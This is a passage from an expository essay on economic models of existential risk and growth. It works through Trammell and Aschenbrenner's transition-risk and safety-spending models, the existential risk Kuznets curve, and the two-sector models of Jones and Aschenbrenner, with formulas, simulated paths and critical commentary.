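Suppose ζ is 2, technology grows at 2 percent a year today, and the state hazard is 0.1 percent a year. If today's transition hazard is also 0.1 percent, b is 2.5 and g* is 2 percent, the same as the present rate. If the transition hazard is 0.9 percent, b is 22.5 and g* is about 0.67 percent, a third of the present rate. The table shows both cases over a range of technology levels that takes a century to cross at 2 percent growth.

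| Growth per year | Years to cross the range | Cumulative risk, transition hazard 0.1% today | Chance of survival | Cumulative risk, transition hazard 0.9% today | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2,000 | 2.01 | 13.5% | 2.05 | 12.9% |
| 0.67% | 300 | 0.33 | 71.7% | 0.60 | 54.9% |
| 1% | 200 | 0.25 | 77.9% | 0.65 | 52.2% |
| 2% | 100 | 0.20 | 81.9% | 1.00 | 36.8% |
| 4% | 50 | 0.25 | 77.9% | 1.85 | 15.7% |

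With ζ = 2, growing at half or twice the safest rate raises cumulative risk by a quarter. Growing at three times the safest rate, as in the 2 percent row of the second case, raises it by two thirds.

The safest rate is also sensitive to ζ, the least certain number in the formula. If the hazards at today's 2 percent growth are held fixed, the safest rate changes with ζ as follows.

| Speed exponent ζ | Safest growth rate, transition hazard 0.1% today | Safest growth rate, transition hazard 0.9% today |
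|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 16.2% | 2.2% |
| 1.5 | 3.2% | 0.73% |
| 2 | 2% | 0.67% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 0.76% |

If ζ is only 1.1, the present growth rate is slightly too slow even when transition risk makes up nine tenths of the total hazard. Most of that risk comes from discoveries that will be almost equally dangerous at any speed, so slowing down does little to reduce it. The case for slower growth therefore requires new technology to be considerably more dangerous when it arrives quickly, not just dangerous in general.

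The safest speed can also differ between levels of technology. Since each level contributes separately to X, the formula for g* applies to each level with its own values of a and b. If ζ is above 1, civilisation minimises risk by moving quickly through levels where it is dangerous to remain and slowly through levels where the next discoveries are dangerous. For example, a country with missiles on alert might develop better early-warning systems quickly but proceed slowly with experiments on new pathogens.

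### The revised case for growth

Trammell and Aschenbrenner made the risk-minimising growth rate central to their December 2025 revision. In the 2024 version, they stressed that acceleration has an ambiguous effect on transition risk. They write in the revision's abstract that, given technology's indirect benefits for safety, the safest growth rate "is typically positive and may easily be high." Growth brings forward technical solutions to existing dangers and makes a planner willing to pay more for safety.

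They add that below this rate, faster growth raises consumption and lowers cumulative risk, so there is no trade-off between the two. Above it, society has to choose between becoming richer sooner and being safer. In the first case of the illustration, raising growth from 1 to 2 percent does not increase cumulative risk, but raising it from 2 to 4 percent does.

According to 2PM, transition risk can make the safest growth rate finite, but the rate remains positive as long as there is any state risk. The formula for g* agrees, since g* is above zero whenever a is. But the safest rate may be so close to zero that this result has little practical importance. If the state hazard were 0.001 percent a year and the transition hazard 0.9 percent, with ζ = 2, the safest growth rate would be about 0.07 percent a year, and technology would take roughly a thousand years to double.

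Whether the safest rate is high depends on the sizes of the two hazards and on ζ, none of which can be derived mathematically. In the second case of the illustration, slowing growth from 2 percent to 0.67 percent lowers cumulative risk from 1 to 0.6. This requires only that overlapping experiments make one another more dangerous and that growth is already above the safest rate. Web Smith therefore goes too far in claiming, in 2PM, that slower progress is safer only under "extremely narrow conditions."

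### Stopping and slowing down

If all risk is transition risk, stopping technological progress for good is the safest course at any ζ above zero, because no further risk arises without further experiments. But slowing progress can still increase risk, so it does not necessarily provide even part of the safety of stopping.

Suppose ζ is 0.5, and crossing the coming range of technology at normal speed takes a century and adds 0.1 to cumulative risk. At a hundredth of that speed, the yearly hazard is a tenth as high, but the crossing takes ten thousand years, so it adds 1. Going even slower would add more risk, but stopping technology altogether would reduce the risk to zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner explain that a civilisation that slows down still reaches all the later levels of technology and changes only the risk it takes at each, while one that stops never reaches them.

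A slowdown can reduce risk over a limited period, so concern for the near future can again favour it. In the same example, the slow civilisation takes on a risk of 0.01 in the first century, compared with 0.1 for the fast one. The slow civilisation has also crossed only a hundredth of the range by then.

In a model with only transition risk, a temporary halt to research does not change cumulative risk if research then resumes at its old pace, because the same experiments take place at the same speed, only later. If researchers speed up afterwards to catch up, the effect depends on ζ. Suppose ζ = 2 and the transition hazard is 0.1 percent a year at the normal pace of research. Four years at that pace add 0.004 to cumulative risk. Two years of no research followed by two years at double speed reach the same level of technology but add 0.008. With ζ = 1, both schedules add 0.004.

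When ζ is above 1, slowing down can make permanent survival possible even if technology never stops advancing. For example, suppose ζ = 2, α = 0, and the transition hazard starts at 0.1 percent a year. If technology starts at 1 and rises by a third of a unit every century, the hazard stays constant and catastrophe is certain eventually. If technology instead follows the path (1 + t)^(1/3), with t in centuries, it starts at the same speed but keeps slowing down, and the hazard falls like (1 + t)^(−4/3). Cumulative risk is then 0.3, and the chance of permanent survival is 74.1 percent. Technology still rises without limit, but it takes 99,900 years to reach level 10 instead of 2,700.

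Even a small constant state hazard would make this strategy fail. A hazard of 0.001 percent a year would add about 1 to cumulative risk by the time technology reached level 10, and would keep adding risk without limit afterwards. Stopping technological progress permanently would fail for the same reason.

State risk therefore gives civilisation a reason to keep advancing, but not necessarily forever. If technology reached a level with no state hazard, civilisation could stop there and avoid all later transition risk. But if the state hazard approached zero as technology advanced without ever reaching it, stopping at any level would leave a small permanent hazard. Permanent survival would then require endless progress, and the danger of new discoveries would have to fall fast enough to keep their total risk finite.

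## Giving up consumption for safety

The danger from technology depends partly on how much consumption a society will give up to reduce it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) add this choice after presenting the model with state risk alone. Technology still grows exogenously, but a planner now decides how much consumption to sacrifice to lower the hazard rate. New technology always raises the hazard rate unless she responds, but the rate can eventually fall because she gives up more consumption for safety as society grows richer.

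### The model

The technology level A is the most that society could consume, and it grows at a constant rate g. The planner chooses the share x that society actually consumes:

C = A·x, with x between 0 and 1.

Society gives up the remaining share, 1 − x, for safety. The hazard rate is

δ = δ̄ · A^α · x^β, with α > 0, β > α and β > 1.

The constant δ̄ sets the overall scale of the hazard. A one percent increase in technology raises the hazard by about α percent, and a one percent increase in the share consumed raises it by about β percent. This function closely follows the pollution function in Nancy Stokey's 1998 article *Are There Limits to Growth?*. Stokey studied how much a growing economy should sacrifice to limit environmental damage, while Trammell and Aschenbrenner study how growth affects the chance of a single irreversible event.

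The restriction α > 0 is a pessimistic assumption. It means that, with x fixed, the hazard rises for as long as technology advances, as many people think it has so far.

The restriction β > α makes it possible to buy safety out of growth. Since x = C/A, the hazard can also be written as

δ = δ̄ · C^β / A^(β−α).

If society keeps its consumption constant and spends everything it gains from new technology on safety, the hazard falls. With α = 1 and β = 2, doubling technology halves the hazard. If β were no greater than α, the hazard would not fall, and society could avoid catastrophe only by letting its consumption shrink towards zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner regard that as another way of destroying civilisation, so when β is no greater than α, the speed of growth has no effect on survival.

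The restriction β > 1 means that safety has diminishing returns. With β = 2, cutting consumption from 100 to 90 percent of its potential removes 19 percent of the hazard, but cutting it from 20 to 10 percent removes only 3 percent of the original hazard. Trammell and Aschenbrenner support the restriction with a 2024 estimate by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley that $400 billion of well-chosen spending over a decade would lower that decade's risk of catastrophe from 1.85 percent by at least 0.1 percentage points. Spending about 0.06 percent of world consumption to reduce risk by 5 percent implies a β above 86. The paper's simulation uses a β of only 2, partly to make the curves easy to read.

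### When the planner starts to pay

The planner maximises expected discounted welfare, with units chosen so that life at a consumption of 1 is no better than death. Let V be the value she places on civilisation's whole future, this time with discounting. A catastrophe would reduce her welfare by V.

Suppose she lets society consume one percent more. Welfare rises in proportion to C·u′(C), which equals C^(1−γ). The hazard rises by β percent, so the expected loss from catastrophe rises in proportion to βδV. If the gain is larger she should allow more consumption, and if the loss is larger she should allow less. At the best choice of x the two are equal:

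C^(1−γ) = β·δ·V.

The last unit of consumption given up is then worth exactly as much as the risk it removes.

When technology is primitive, the gain exceeds the loss even if society consumes everything it can, because people are poor and value extra consumption highly, and the hazard is still low. The planner therefore sets x = 1 and sacrifices no consumption. While x stays at 1, the hazard rises at the rate αg.

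This cannot last. At x = 1, the condition for making no sacrifice is

A^(−(α+γ−1)) ≥ δ̄·β·V.

As technology advances, the left side falls exponentially if γ is at least 1. The right side rises because better technology allows more consumption at the same hazard, which makes the future more valuable. The two sides are equal at only one date, after which the planner gives up a growing share of potential consumption. The hazard then falls if γ is above 1.

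The result is an existential risk Kuznets curve. A Kuznets curve describes something that first rises and then falls as a country grows richer, such as inequality or pollution. In *Securing posterity*, published in Works in Progress, Aschenbrenner attributes the eventual fall in risk to the higher value that richer people place on life.

### Why long-run survival requires γ above 1

Whether the hazard falls fast enough for permanent survival depends on γ. Rearranging the planner's condition gives

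δ = C^(1−γ) / (β·V).

The numerator is the welfare from a one percent increase in consumption, and it behaves differently on either side of γ = 1.

If γ is above 1, an extra one percent matters less and less as people grow richer. Utility has an upper limit of 1/(γ−1), so V approaches a ceiling of 1/(ρ(γ−1)), where ρ is the discount rate. With V nearly constant, the hazard falls in proportion to C^(1−γ). To find how fast consumption grows, substitute the hazard function into the planner's condition:

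C^(β+γ−1) = A^(β−α) / (β·δ̄·V).

In the long run consumption therefore grows at (β−α)g/(β+γ−1), and the hazard declines at γ − 1 times that rate:

rate of decline = (β−α)(γ−1)g / (β+γ−1).

Because risk falls by a steady percentage, cumulative risk is finite, and civilisation has a chance of surviving permanently. Consumption also keeps growing, though more slowly than technology. With α = 1, β = 2 and technology growing at 2 percent a year, risk declines as follows:

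| Curvature γ | Long-run decline of the hazard per year | Years for the hazard to halve |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.1% | about 730 |
| 1.5 | 0.4% | 173 |
| 2 | 0.67% | 104 |
| 3 | 1% | 69 |

If γ equals 1, a one percent increase in consumption always adds the same amount of utility. Utility has no upper limit and V grows roughly linearly over time, so the hazard falls like 1/t. This is slightly too slow to leave any chance of avoiding catastrophe forever.

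If γ is below 1, the value of one percent more consumption rises as people grow richer. The value of the future rises at the same rate, so the planner has no reason to keep reducing the hazard, which settles at a constant level above zero. Catastrophe is again certain eventually, and faster growth can bring it closer. For example, if γ is 0.5, the discount rate and growth rate are both 2 percent, α is 1 and β is 2, the hazard settles at 0.5 percent a year, and civilisation can expect to last another 200 years from then on. If technology had stopped early, at a level with a hazard of 0.024 percent a year, civilisation could have expected about 4,200 years. The planner still prefers growth because she values the extra wealth more than the lost time.

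Survival also requires technology to keep advancing quickly. Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider a permanent slowdown after which technology grows like t^k instead of exponentially. With γ above 1, survival is then possible only if

k > (β+γ−1) / ((β−α)(γ−1)).

With γ = 1.5, α = 1 and β = 2, technology has to grow faster than t^5 for there to be any chance of avoiding catastrophe. If it grew linearly, the hazard would fall only like t^(−0.2), and catastrophe would be certain even under the best safety policy.

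### A simulated time of perils

Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate the model with a discount rate of 2 percent, technology growth of 2 percent, γ = 1.5, α = 1, β = 2 and δ̄ = 0.00012. Year 0 is 1949, when nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, so year 75 is roughly the present. Technology starts at A = 2, a level they chose to make a year of life in year 75 worth four times yearly consumption. The hazard in year 75 is about 0.1 percent.

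Working their formulas through gives approximately the following path, with consumption in year 75 set to 1.

| Year | Potential consumption | Share consumed (x) | Actual consumption | Hazard per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 1 | 100% | 1 | 0.11% |
| 100 | 1.6 | 100% | 1.6 | 0.18% |
| 200 | 12 | 29% | 3.5 | 0.11% |
| 300 | 90 | 8% | 7.6 | 0.07% |
| 400 | 665 | 2.5% | 17 | 0.045% |

The probability of surviving forever from year 75 onwards is about 65 percent. If the planner never responded, the hazard would start at the same level but keep rising by 2 percent a year, and catastrophe would be certain.

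Most of the risk comes after the hazard peaks around year 100. A 65 percent chance of survival corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.43, of which only about 0.04 comes before the peak and about a quarter comes after year 400. The planner accepts a 35 percent chance of catastrophe because she discounts the future at an ordinary rate, so most of its value to her lies in the next century.

The simulation is not a forecast. The timing of the peak is an assumption, because Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose the hazard parameters to put it around year 100. Web Smith, commenting on the revised paper in 2PM, writes that "growth builds its own seatbelts." In this simulation, that safety requires large sacrifices in the later centuries. By year 200, people are giving up 71 percent of their potential consumption for it, although they still consume three and a half times as much as today.

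The sharp turn in year 100 is a weakness the model shares with Stokey's. The hazard rises only while society spends nothing on safety, whereas over the past century both the hazard and safety spending have probably risen. Trammell and Aschenbrenner attribute the problem to the limited benefit of the first bit of safety spending in the model. They therefore try a hazard function in which that first bit is extremely effective. The planner then always spends something on safety, and the hazard rises and then falls smoothly, with the same long-run rate of decline as before.

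They also derive a hazard function from a more concrete story. Each unit of consumption carries some risk of causing a catastrophe, and society can protect it with several independent safeguards, all of which have to fail. The hazard is then

δ = δ̄·A·x·e^(−b(1−x)/x),

where b measures how effective each safeguard is. Since each additional safeguard removes a constant percentage of the remaining risk, safety costs less than in the main model. The hazard eventually declines at g(γ−1), which is 1 percent a year with the simulation's values instead of 0.4 percent, and the share consumed falls more slowly. The Kuznets curve therefore does not depend on one particular formula. It does depend on safety being affordable. With the function δ = A·x, for example, α equals β and catastrophe is certain under optimal policy.

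### How acceleration lowers risk

As in the model without policy, faster progress shortens the time spent at each technology level. Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate this with a sudden jump in year 75 that moves technology ten years ahead. The hazard immediately rises from 0.1 to about 0.12 percent a year. But civilisation skips ten years of risk, which lowers cumulative risk by

0.001 × ∫ e^(0.02t) dt = 0.05 × (e^0.2 − 1) ≈ 0.011, with the integral running from 0 to 10.

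This multiplies the probability of survival by about 1.011 and raises it from 65 percent by about 0.7 percentage points.

A permanent change in growth has a much larger effect. If technology grew at 1 percent a year from year 75 onwards, cumulative risk would at least double, and the probability of survival would be at most 42 percent. At 4 percent growth, the probability of survival would be at least 81 percent.

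The planner's response strengthens the case for acceleration because richer societies give up more consumption for safety. In the simulation, she lowers the hazard enough to make permanent survival possible, even though technology becomes ever more dangerous. If she never responded, the ten-year jump would not raise the chance of permanent survival.

Faster growth in the future also justifies more safety now, because people who expect to be much richer soon place a higher value, V, on the future. Once the planner has begun giving up consumption for safety, the hazard at a given technology level is proportional to V^(−β/(β+γ−1)). With the simulation's values, a 10 percent rise in V lowers the hazard by about 7 percent. This effect is limited because V can never exceed 100 in the simulation and is already about 73 when the hazard peaks. However fast future growth is, it would lower the hazard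 at that level of technology by at most about 22 percent. Before the planner starts giving up consumption, a more valuable future does not change the hazard unless it leads the planner to start earlier.

A change in the level of technology has a different effect. In the simulation, using 10 percent more technology for a year raises that year's hazard by 10 percent if society has not yet begun giving up consumption for safety. If it has, the planner responds to the extra wealth by giving up more consumption, and the hazard falls by about 2 percent. A temporary restriction on technology can therefore lower risk in a society that has not begun making this sacrifice and raise it slightly in one that has.

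### Growth and patience

People who worry about the long-term future often argue that society should discount it less. In this model, a lower discount rate also reduces risk, because it raises V and so makes the planner willing to give up more consumption for safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that, in the long run, multiplying technology by a factor m multiplies the hazard by m^(−(β−α)(γ−1)/(β+γ−1)), while dividing the discount rate by m multiplies the hazard by m^(−β/(β+γ−1)).

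Halving the discount rate and doubling technology have equal effects on the hazard when γ = 2 + α/(β−α), which is 3 for the simulation's α and β. Doubling technology can have the larger effect only if γ is above 2. With γ = 1.5, halving the discount rate from 2 to 1 percent would eventually lower the hazard at each date by 43 percent, while doubling technology would lower it by 13 percent. At 2 percent growth, technology takes 35 years to double.

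Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that a temporary stagnation can do about as much long-run harm as a lasting decline in concern for the future. The two effects are of the same order of magnitude, but at their central parameter values, a change in patience has about four times the effect of an equal proportional change in technology. This comparison does not account for how hard each is to change. Moral arguments for patience have a long history and an uncertain effect on policy, and the model does not include the cost of achieving faster growth.

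### Transition risk under optimal policy

The planner can also respond to the danger of developing new technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add the speed of progress, Ȧ, to the hazard function:

δ = δ̄ · A^α · Ȧ^ζ · x^β.

At a constant growth rate, the speed of progress is proportional to the technology level, so the model works exactly as before with α + ζ in place of α. Survival now requires β > α + ζ, and there is still a Kuznets curve.

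Without a policy response, acceleration lowers cumulative risk only if the speed exponent ζ is below 1. This is still the threshold while the planner makes no sacrifices. Once she does, a brief acceleration leads her to cut consumption further. Her condition gives an x proportional to Ȧ^(−ζ/(β+γ−1)), and substituting this into the hazard function makes the hazard proportional to Ȧ^(ζ(γ−1)/(β+γ−1)). Since the time spent at each technology level is proportional to 1/Ȧ, acceleration lowers cumulative risk if the exponent on Ȧ is below 1, which means

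ζ < 1 + β/(γ−1).

With β = 2 and γ = 1.5, the threshold is 5. Suppose ζ is 2 and progress briefly doubles in speed. If the planner did not respond, the hazard would quadruple and the risk from the range of technology covered during the acceleration would double. Instead, the planner cuts consumption by 43 percent while the acceleration lasts, so the hazard rises by only 32 percent and the risk from that range falls by about a third.

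A higher γ weakens this result, although it helps survival in the long run. When γ is high, further cuts in consumption quickly become painful, so the planner cuts less. With γ = 3 in the same example, she cuts consumption by 29 percent. The hazard doubles, which exactly cancels the shorter exposure.

The higher threshold doesn't help much in judging an acceleration today. In the simulation, the planner gives up no consumption for safety until about year 100, so the threshold in year 75 is still 1. A real society already spends something on safety, but for the higher threshold to apply, it would have to respond to faster research by immediately giving up much more consumption. The formula also covers only brief accelerations. A long one changes the value of the future, and when discoveries are dangerous, faster growth may make the future worth less and weaken the case for giving up consumption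 to protect it.

The result also relies on one safety effort covering many experiments at once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of two risky experiments, with β close to 1 and ζ equal to 1. If the experiments run one after the other, halving the risk of each means halving consumption for two periods. If they run together, halving consumption for one period halves both risks. But when each experiment needs its own protection, such as laboratory equipment, running both at once saves nothing, and most of the advantage of acceleration disappears. Acceleration might even become a disadvantage, because giving up all the consumption in one period hurts more than spreading the loss over two, and the planner might then choose less protection. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that in other plausible models, policy would probably not favour acceleration in this way.

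### What the model assumes about society

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, growth lowers risk largely because it brings forward the day when regulation becomes severe, so they stress that their results are not an argument against regulating risky technology. They contrast this position with Marc Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of 2023, which readers might take to mean that society should never give up much consumption for safety. For some hazard functions, the best policy stops consumption from growing. Technology still advances, but society spends the gains on protection. A more patient planner is more likely to choose this policy.

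The results also assume that policy is optimal, or eventually becomes so. The planner can care little about distant generations, but she has to weigh consumption correctly against safety. According to the working paper's abstract, only "sufficiently extreme" policy failures or direct contributions of acceleration to risk can offset the benefits of acceleration. Whether actual failures are that extreme is an empirical question, but Shulman and Thornley's estimate suggests that they are at least large. Under the simulation's present-day values, the safety spending Shulman and Thornley describe would be worth well over ten times what it costs, and a planner following the optimal path would already have funded it.

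Thorstad's objection is more basic. According to *Summary*, a digest of his paper *High Risk, Low Reward*, he considers the Kuznets curve the best argument for a time of perils. But he argues that it treats consumption as the source of danger, when technology plausibly causes the most worrying risks, and that more work on safety may not be enough to contain them. He was criticising an earlier version of the model, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe the 2024 version withstands his criticism. In this version, technology raises the hazard if the share consumed stays the same. But if the amount consumed stays the same, technology lowers the hazard, because the model assumes that β is greater than α. Thorstad's worry therefore still applies to that assumption. If a cheap laboratory could one day make a virus that no amount of spending could detect or stop, growing richer would not make civilisation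 safe.

The model treats technological growth as exogenous, so technology still advances at 2 percent a year even though, by year 400 of the simulation, society gives up more than 97 percent of its potential consumption for safety, partly through bans on risky technology. In practice, such bans would probably slow research. The planner also cannot choose what researchers work on, so she can pay for more disease monitoring but cannot move scientists from a dangerous field to a protective one.

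## Dividing research between consumption and safety

Jones and Aschenbrenner let the planner decide what researchers work on. Growth in their models is endogenous, so a society that wants more safety can move scientists and workers out of the consumption industries, but consumption then grows more slowly.

### Research that saves lives

In Jones's simplest model, all research carries a small risk of disaster. The fuller model in *Life and Growth* adds research that makes people safer. Jones gives medical innovations, anti-lock brakes and aircraft autopilots as examples. The economy has two stocks of ideas, A for consumption goods and B for life-saving goods, and each makes the workers in its own sector more productive:

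C = A·L_C and H = B·L_H.

C and H are the quantities of the two kinds of goods, and L_C and L_H are the numbers of workers who make them. Scientists add to each stock separately:

dA/dt = S_A^λ A^φ and dB/dt = S_B^λ B^φ,

where S_A and S_B are the numbers of scientists in the two fields. (Jones also allows ideas to raise output more or less than proportionally. The formulas here use the proportional case.) The planner chooses how many people do research, how to divide the scientists between the two fields, and how to divide the workers.

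A person's yearly risk of death is h^(−β), where h is the quantity of life-saving goods per person. With β = 1/2, doubling h cuts the risk by 29 percent.

Jones begins with a "rule of thumb" that keeps all three shares fixed. Consumption and life-saving goods per person then both grow at the rate g = λn/(1−φ), where n is the population growth rate, and mortality falls at the rate βg.

In the optimal allocation, the planner sets the ratio of life-saving workers to consumption workers equal to βδW, where δ is now the mortality rate and W is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. Growth lowers δ, but if γ is above 1 it also raises W. If both kinds of goods grew at g, δ would fall at βg and W would rise at (γ−1)g. So when γ is above 1 + β, W rises faster than δ falls, and the planner keeps moving people into the life-saving sector. Jones's 2013 research summary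 for the US National Bureau of Economic Research describes the same shift among scientists, for whom inventing life-saving ideas becomes relatively more rewarding as society grows richer.

Write r for λ/(1−φ), the percentage by which technology eventually rises if the number of researchers rises by one percent. When γ is above 1 + β, consumption per person grows in the long run at

g × (1 + β(1+r)) / (1 + (γ−1)(1+r)).

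In Jones's example, concern for safety could slow consumption growth from 4 to 1 percent a year. The formula gives these figures if population grows at 2 percent a year, r is 2, β is 1/2 and γ is 4. The share of scientists working on consumption then falls by 1 percent a year. Consumption never stops growing. GDP growth does not slow, because GDP also counts life-saving goods.

This model cannot show whether growth endangers civilisation, because its consumption goods are harmless and its mortality rate covers only individual deaths, not a catastrophe that kills everyone.

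### Consumption that creates danger

Aschenbrenner keeps the two sectors but makes consumption dangerous. In his 2019 paper, δ is the hazard rate for civilisation as a whole:

δ = δ̄·C^ε·H^(−β).

One percent more consumption raises the hazard by about ε percent, and one percent more safety goods lowers it by about β percent. This β differs from the β in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, which applies to the share consumed. Safety goods include laboratory protection, treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, and locks that prevent an accidental launch. B is now the stock of safety knowledge.

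C and H are totals, not amounts per person. The danger of an engineered virus escaping depends on how much hazardous biotechnology the world has, regardless of population. The hazard therefore depends on the size of the economy, and Aschenbrenner calls this the scale effect. If consumption and safety goods both double, the hazard is multiplied by 2^(ε−β). With the values in his simulation, ε = 0.4 and β = 0.3, it rises by 7 percent. If ε were below β, it would fall. Earlier work on catastrophes, including that of Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck, assumed that society could avert each catastrophe by giving up a constant share of consumption, which implies no scale effect.

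Under a rule of thumb that fixes safety's share of the economy, total consumption and total safety goods both grow at g + n, so the hazard grows at (ε−β)(g+n). The simulation has population growth of 1 percent and r = 1.8, which makes g 1.8 percent, so the hazard would rise by 0.28 percent a year. If it started at 0.1 percent, civilisation would have an even chance of lasting 385 years and no chance of surviving permanently. Faster growth brings catastrophe forward under this rule. If population growth and g were both twice as high, the hazard would rise by 0.56 percent a year, and civilisation would have an even chance of lasting 283 years.

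### Moving people into safety

The planner can change the shares. Let W now be the discounted value of the future if civilisation survives, again in years of consumption, so that δW is the expected yearly loss from catastrophe. She sets

safety workers / consumption workers = βδW / (1 − εδW).

The numerator is the benefit of more safety goods. The denominator is the benefit of more consumption (1 in these units) minus the extra danger it causes. With the simulation's ε and β, she assigns about 5 percent of workers to safety when δW is 0.16, a third when it is 1, three quarters when it is 2, and 95 percent when it is 2.4. At 2.5, the extra danger from another unit of consumption would cancel out its benefit.

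So δW can never rise above 1/ε. If γ is above 1, W keeps rising as people get richer, and the hazard eventually has to fall just as fast. In the long run, consumption per person grows at

g × (β − (ε−β)/r) / (γ+ε−1),

and the hazard falls at γ − 1 times that rate. With γ = 1.5 and the other values as before, safety goods per person grow at 1.8 percent a year and consumption at only 0.49 percent. The hazard falls by 0.24 percent a year, so it takes about 280 years to halve.

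The formula gives positive growth only if (ε−β)/β is below r. This condition, together with the sign of ε − β, separates three regimes.

| Allocation | ε below β | ε above β, but (ε−β)/β below r | (ε−β)/β above r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed shares | Hazard falls to zero, survival possible | Hazard rises without limit, catastrophe certain | Hazard rises without limit, catastrophe certain |
| Optimal, γ at most 1 | Hazard falls to zero, survival possible | Hazard falls too slowly or not at all, catastrophe certain | Catastrophe certain |
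| Optimal, γ above 1 | Hazard falls to zero, survival possible | Hazard can rise first but eventually falls fast enough, survival possible | Catastrophe certain |

In his Works in Progress essay, Aschenbrenner describes the three columns as degrees of fragility. In the first, a little pandemic preparedness is enough to offset the risk from air travel. He doubts that the real world is like this, because risk would then never have risen with growth. In the second, risk follows the existential risk Kuznets curve. In the third, weapons of mass destruction might be so easy to build that no safety effort could stop every attempt to use them.

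The outcome in the third column is bleak because population growth raises the hazard faster than safety research can lower it. If nearly everyone works on safety and consumption per person stays constant, better safety knowledge lowers the hazard by βrn a year, but a larger population raises it by the greater amount (ε−β)n. The planner could stop the rise only by cutting consumption per person until life was no longer worth living.

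Aschenbrenner's equations do not support his further claim that, once population growth ended, safety technology would stop improving and leave the hazard at a constant high level, so that the relief would be only temporary. With a constant number of scientists, safety knowledge grows by a smaller percentage each year but without limit, in the long run like t^(1/(1−φ)). If population and consumption are constant, the hazard falls like t^(−β/(1−φ)). With the simulation's φ of 5/6 and a β of 0.3, it falls like t^(−1.8), which is fast enough for permanent survival to be possible. If the hazard starts at 0.1 percent a year, the chance of permanent survival is about 66 percent when safety knowledge initially grows at 1.8 percent, and 22 percent when it initially grows at 0.5 percent. If β is above 1 − φ, as it is here, catastrophe is certain in the third regime only if population grows for ever,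 which current forecasts do not predict. If β is 1 − φ or less, the hazard falls too slowly, and catastrophe is certain even with a constant population.

### A simulated path

Aschenbrenner's simulation uses the middle regime, with a discount rate of 2 percent. He set the remaining parameters to roughly match present conditions: a year of life is worth four years' consumption, consumption per person grows at about 1 percent a year, 95 percent of workers are in the consumption sector, and the hazard is about 0.1 percent a year.

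At first, nearly all workers and scientists produce consumption goods or ideas for them. As people grow richer, the planner moves workers into safety first and scientists only later. The hazard keeps rising for a while because economic growth still adds more risk than safety work removes, and then it declines. At the end of the simulated period, about a thousand years from now, it is still 0.05 percent a year, half its present level.

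The chance of surviving permanently from today is 19.3 percent, which corresponds to a cumulative risk of about 1.65. Most of that risk builds up over the next thousand years. Aschenbrenner warns that the result scales with the assumed present hazard. If the whole hazard curve were half as high, the chance of survival would be 44 percent.

The figure is low partly because the planner is impatient and gives no extra weight to the larger populations of the future. Aschenbrenner calls her path the "democratic possibilities frontier," the best that perfect institutions could achieve for a public that discounts the future at ordinary rates. He does not offer it as a prediction for any actual country.

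### Faster growth, booms and slumps

Aschenbrenner models faster growth by doubling population growth to 2 percent for thirty years. The population ends up about 35 percent larger than it would have been, and the extra scientists produce more ideas for both consumption and safety. He regards this as a stand-in for anything that permanently raises output, such as a better-educated workforce or more research.

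The acceleration makes the hazard rise faster at first and keeps it above its old path for centuries. But people also become richer sooner, so the planner moves workers and scientists into safety sooner, and the hazard peaks and falls earlier. The chance of permanent survival rises from 19.3 to 20.8 percent.

A temporary boom has the opposite effect. If population grows at 2 percent for forty years and then not at all for forty, it returns to its old path. The larger economy creates extra danger during those eighty years without making later generations any richer, and the chance of survival falls by about 0.17 percentage points. A slump followed by a full recovery raises it for the same reason.

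The danger of a slowdown therefore depends on whether growth later catches up. Aschenbrenner writes that even short-term stagnation should "strike fear" into people who care about the long-term future, and that slower growth dramatically lowers the chance of survival. He gives no simulated figure for this. If a permanent loss of output lowered the chance of survival by as much as the simulated acceleration raised it, that chance would fall from 19.3 to about 17.9 percent. This is a serious loss when extinction is at stake, but not a dramatic one compared with the 80 percent risk that remains either way. The estimates are also approximate, because Aschenbrenner had to run the model backwards from the distant future and search for paths that matched until the moment of acceleration, a method he describes as imperfect.

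The long delay also matters politically. In Works in Progress, he points out that an impatient society might slow growth to protect people now alive, leaving later generations with more risk. The people who would bear the extra danger of an acceleration also would not benefit from the earlier decline in risk.

Aschenbrenner also compares growth with patience by asking how much each raises the value that people place on safety.

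| Curvature γ | Discount rate with the same effect as doubling consumption, starting from 2% |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.87% |
| 1.5 | 1.41% |
| 2 | 1% |
| 4 | 0.25% |

He suggests that relieving poverty might therefore reduce existential risk more than persuading people to care about the distant future. But this comparison measures only how much people want safety. Someone lifted out of poverty may value life more but still have no influence over how governments regulate biotechnology. Doubling consumption also takes about seventy years at the simulation's present growth rate.

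### How much depends on the hazard formula

The formula behind the three regimes holds ε and β constant, but in reality both could change. Today's safety technology may be weak compared with what later research will produce. A society that measured ε and β today might then conclude that it was doomed, even though safety would later become the stronger force. It might also wrongly conclude that it was safe if future technologies are harder to control than present ones.

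Society can also influence ε through what it consumes. The formula treats all consumption as equally dangerous, but people could give up the riskiest products and keep the rest. With β = 0.3 and r = 1.8, lowering ε from 0.9 to 0.8 changes the outcome from certain catastrophe to possible survival. Society may therefore not have to choose between extinction and a miserable life in the third regime. A world that banned a few technologies and redirected its luxury spending to protection might be both safe and pleasant.

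These problems weaken the more specific conclusions, including the importance of ε − β and the claim that a permanent acceleration lowers risk. Other conclusions depend less on the formula. If γ is above 1, richer people should be willing to give up a larger share of their consumption for protection, whatever the source of danger. Whether that share responds to danger or stays fixed can also matter a great deal. And a time of perils can arise from a few ordinary assumptions about growth and preferences, without a long list of guesses about future inventions.

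Aschenbrenner recommends acting as if the third regime were false, because nothing can secure a long future if it is true. A similar argument supports growth in general. If growth will continue anyway and always raises risk, civilisation is doomed however fast it grows, so only the possibility that growth always lowers risk should affect the decision. This argument fails if growth raises risk at some times and lowers it at others, as it does on a Kuznets curve. It also ignores how long a doomed civilisation lasts, though a few extra centuries would matter to the people living in them.

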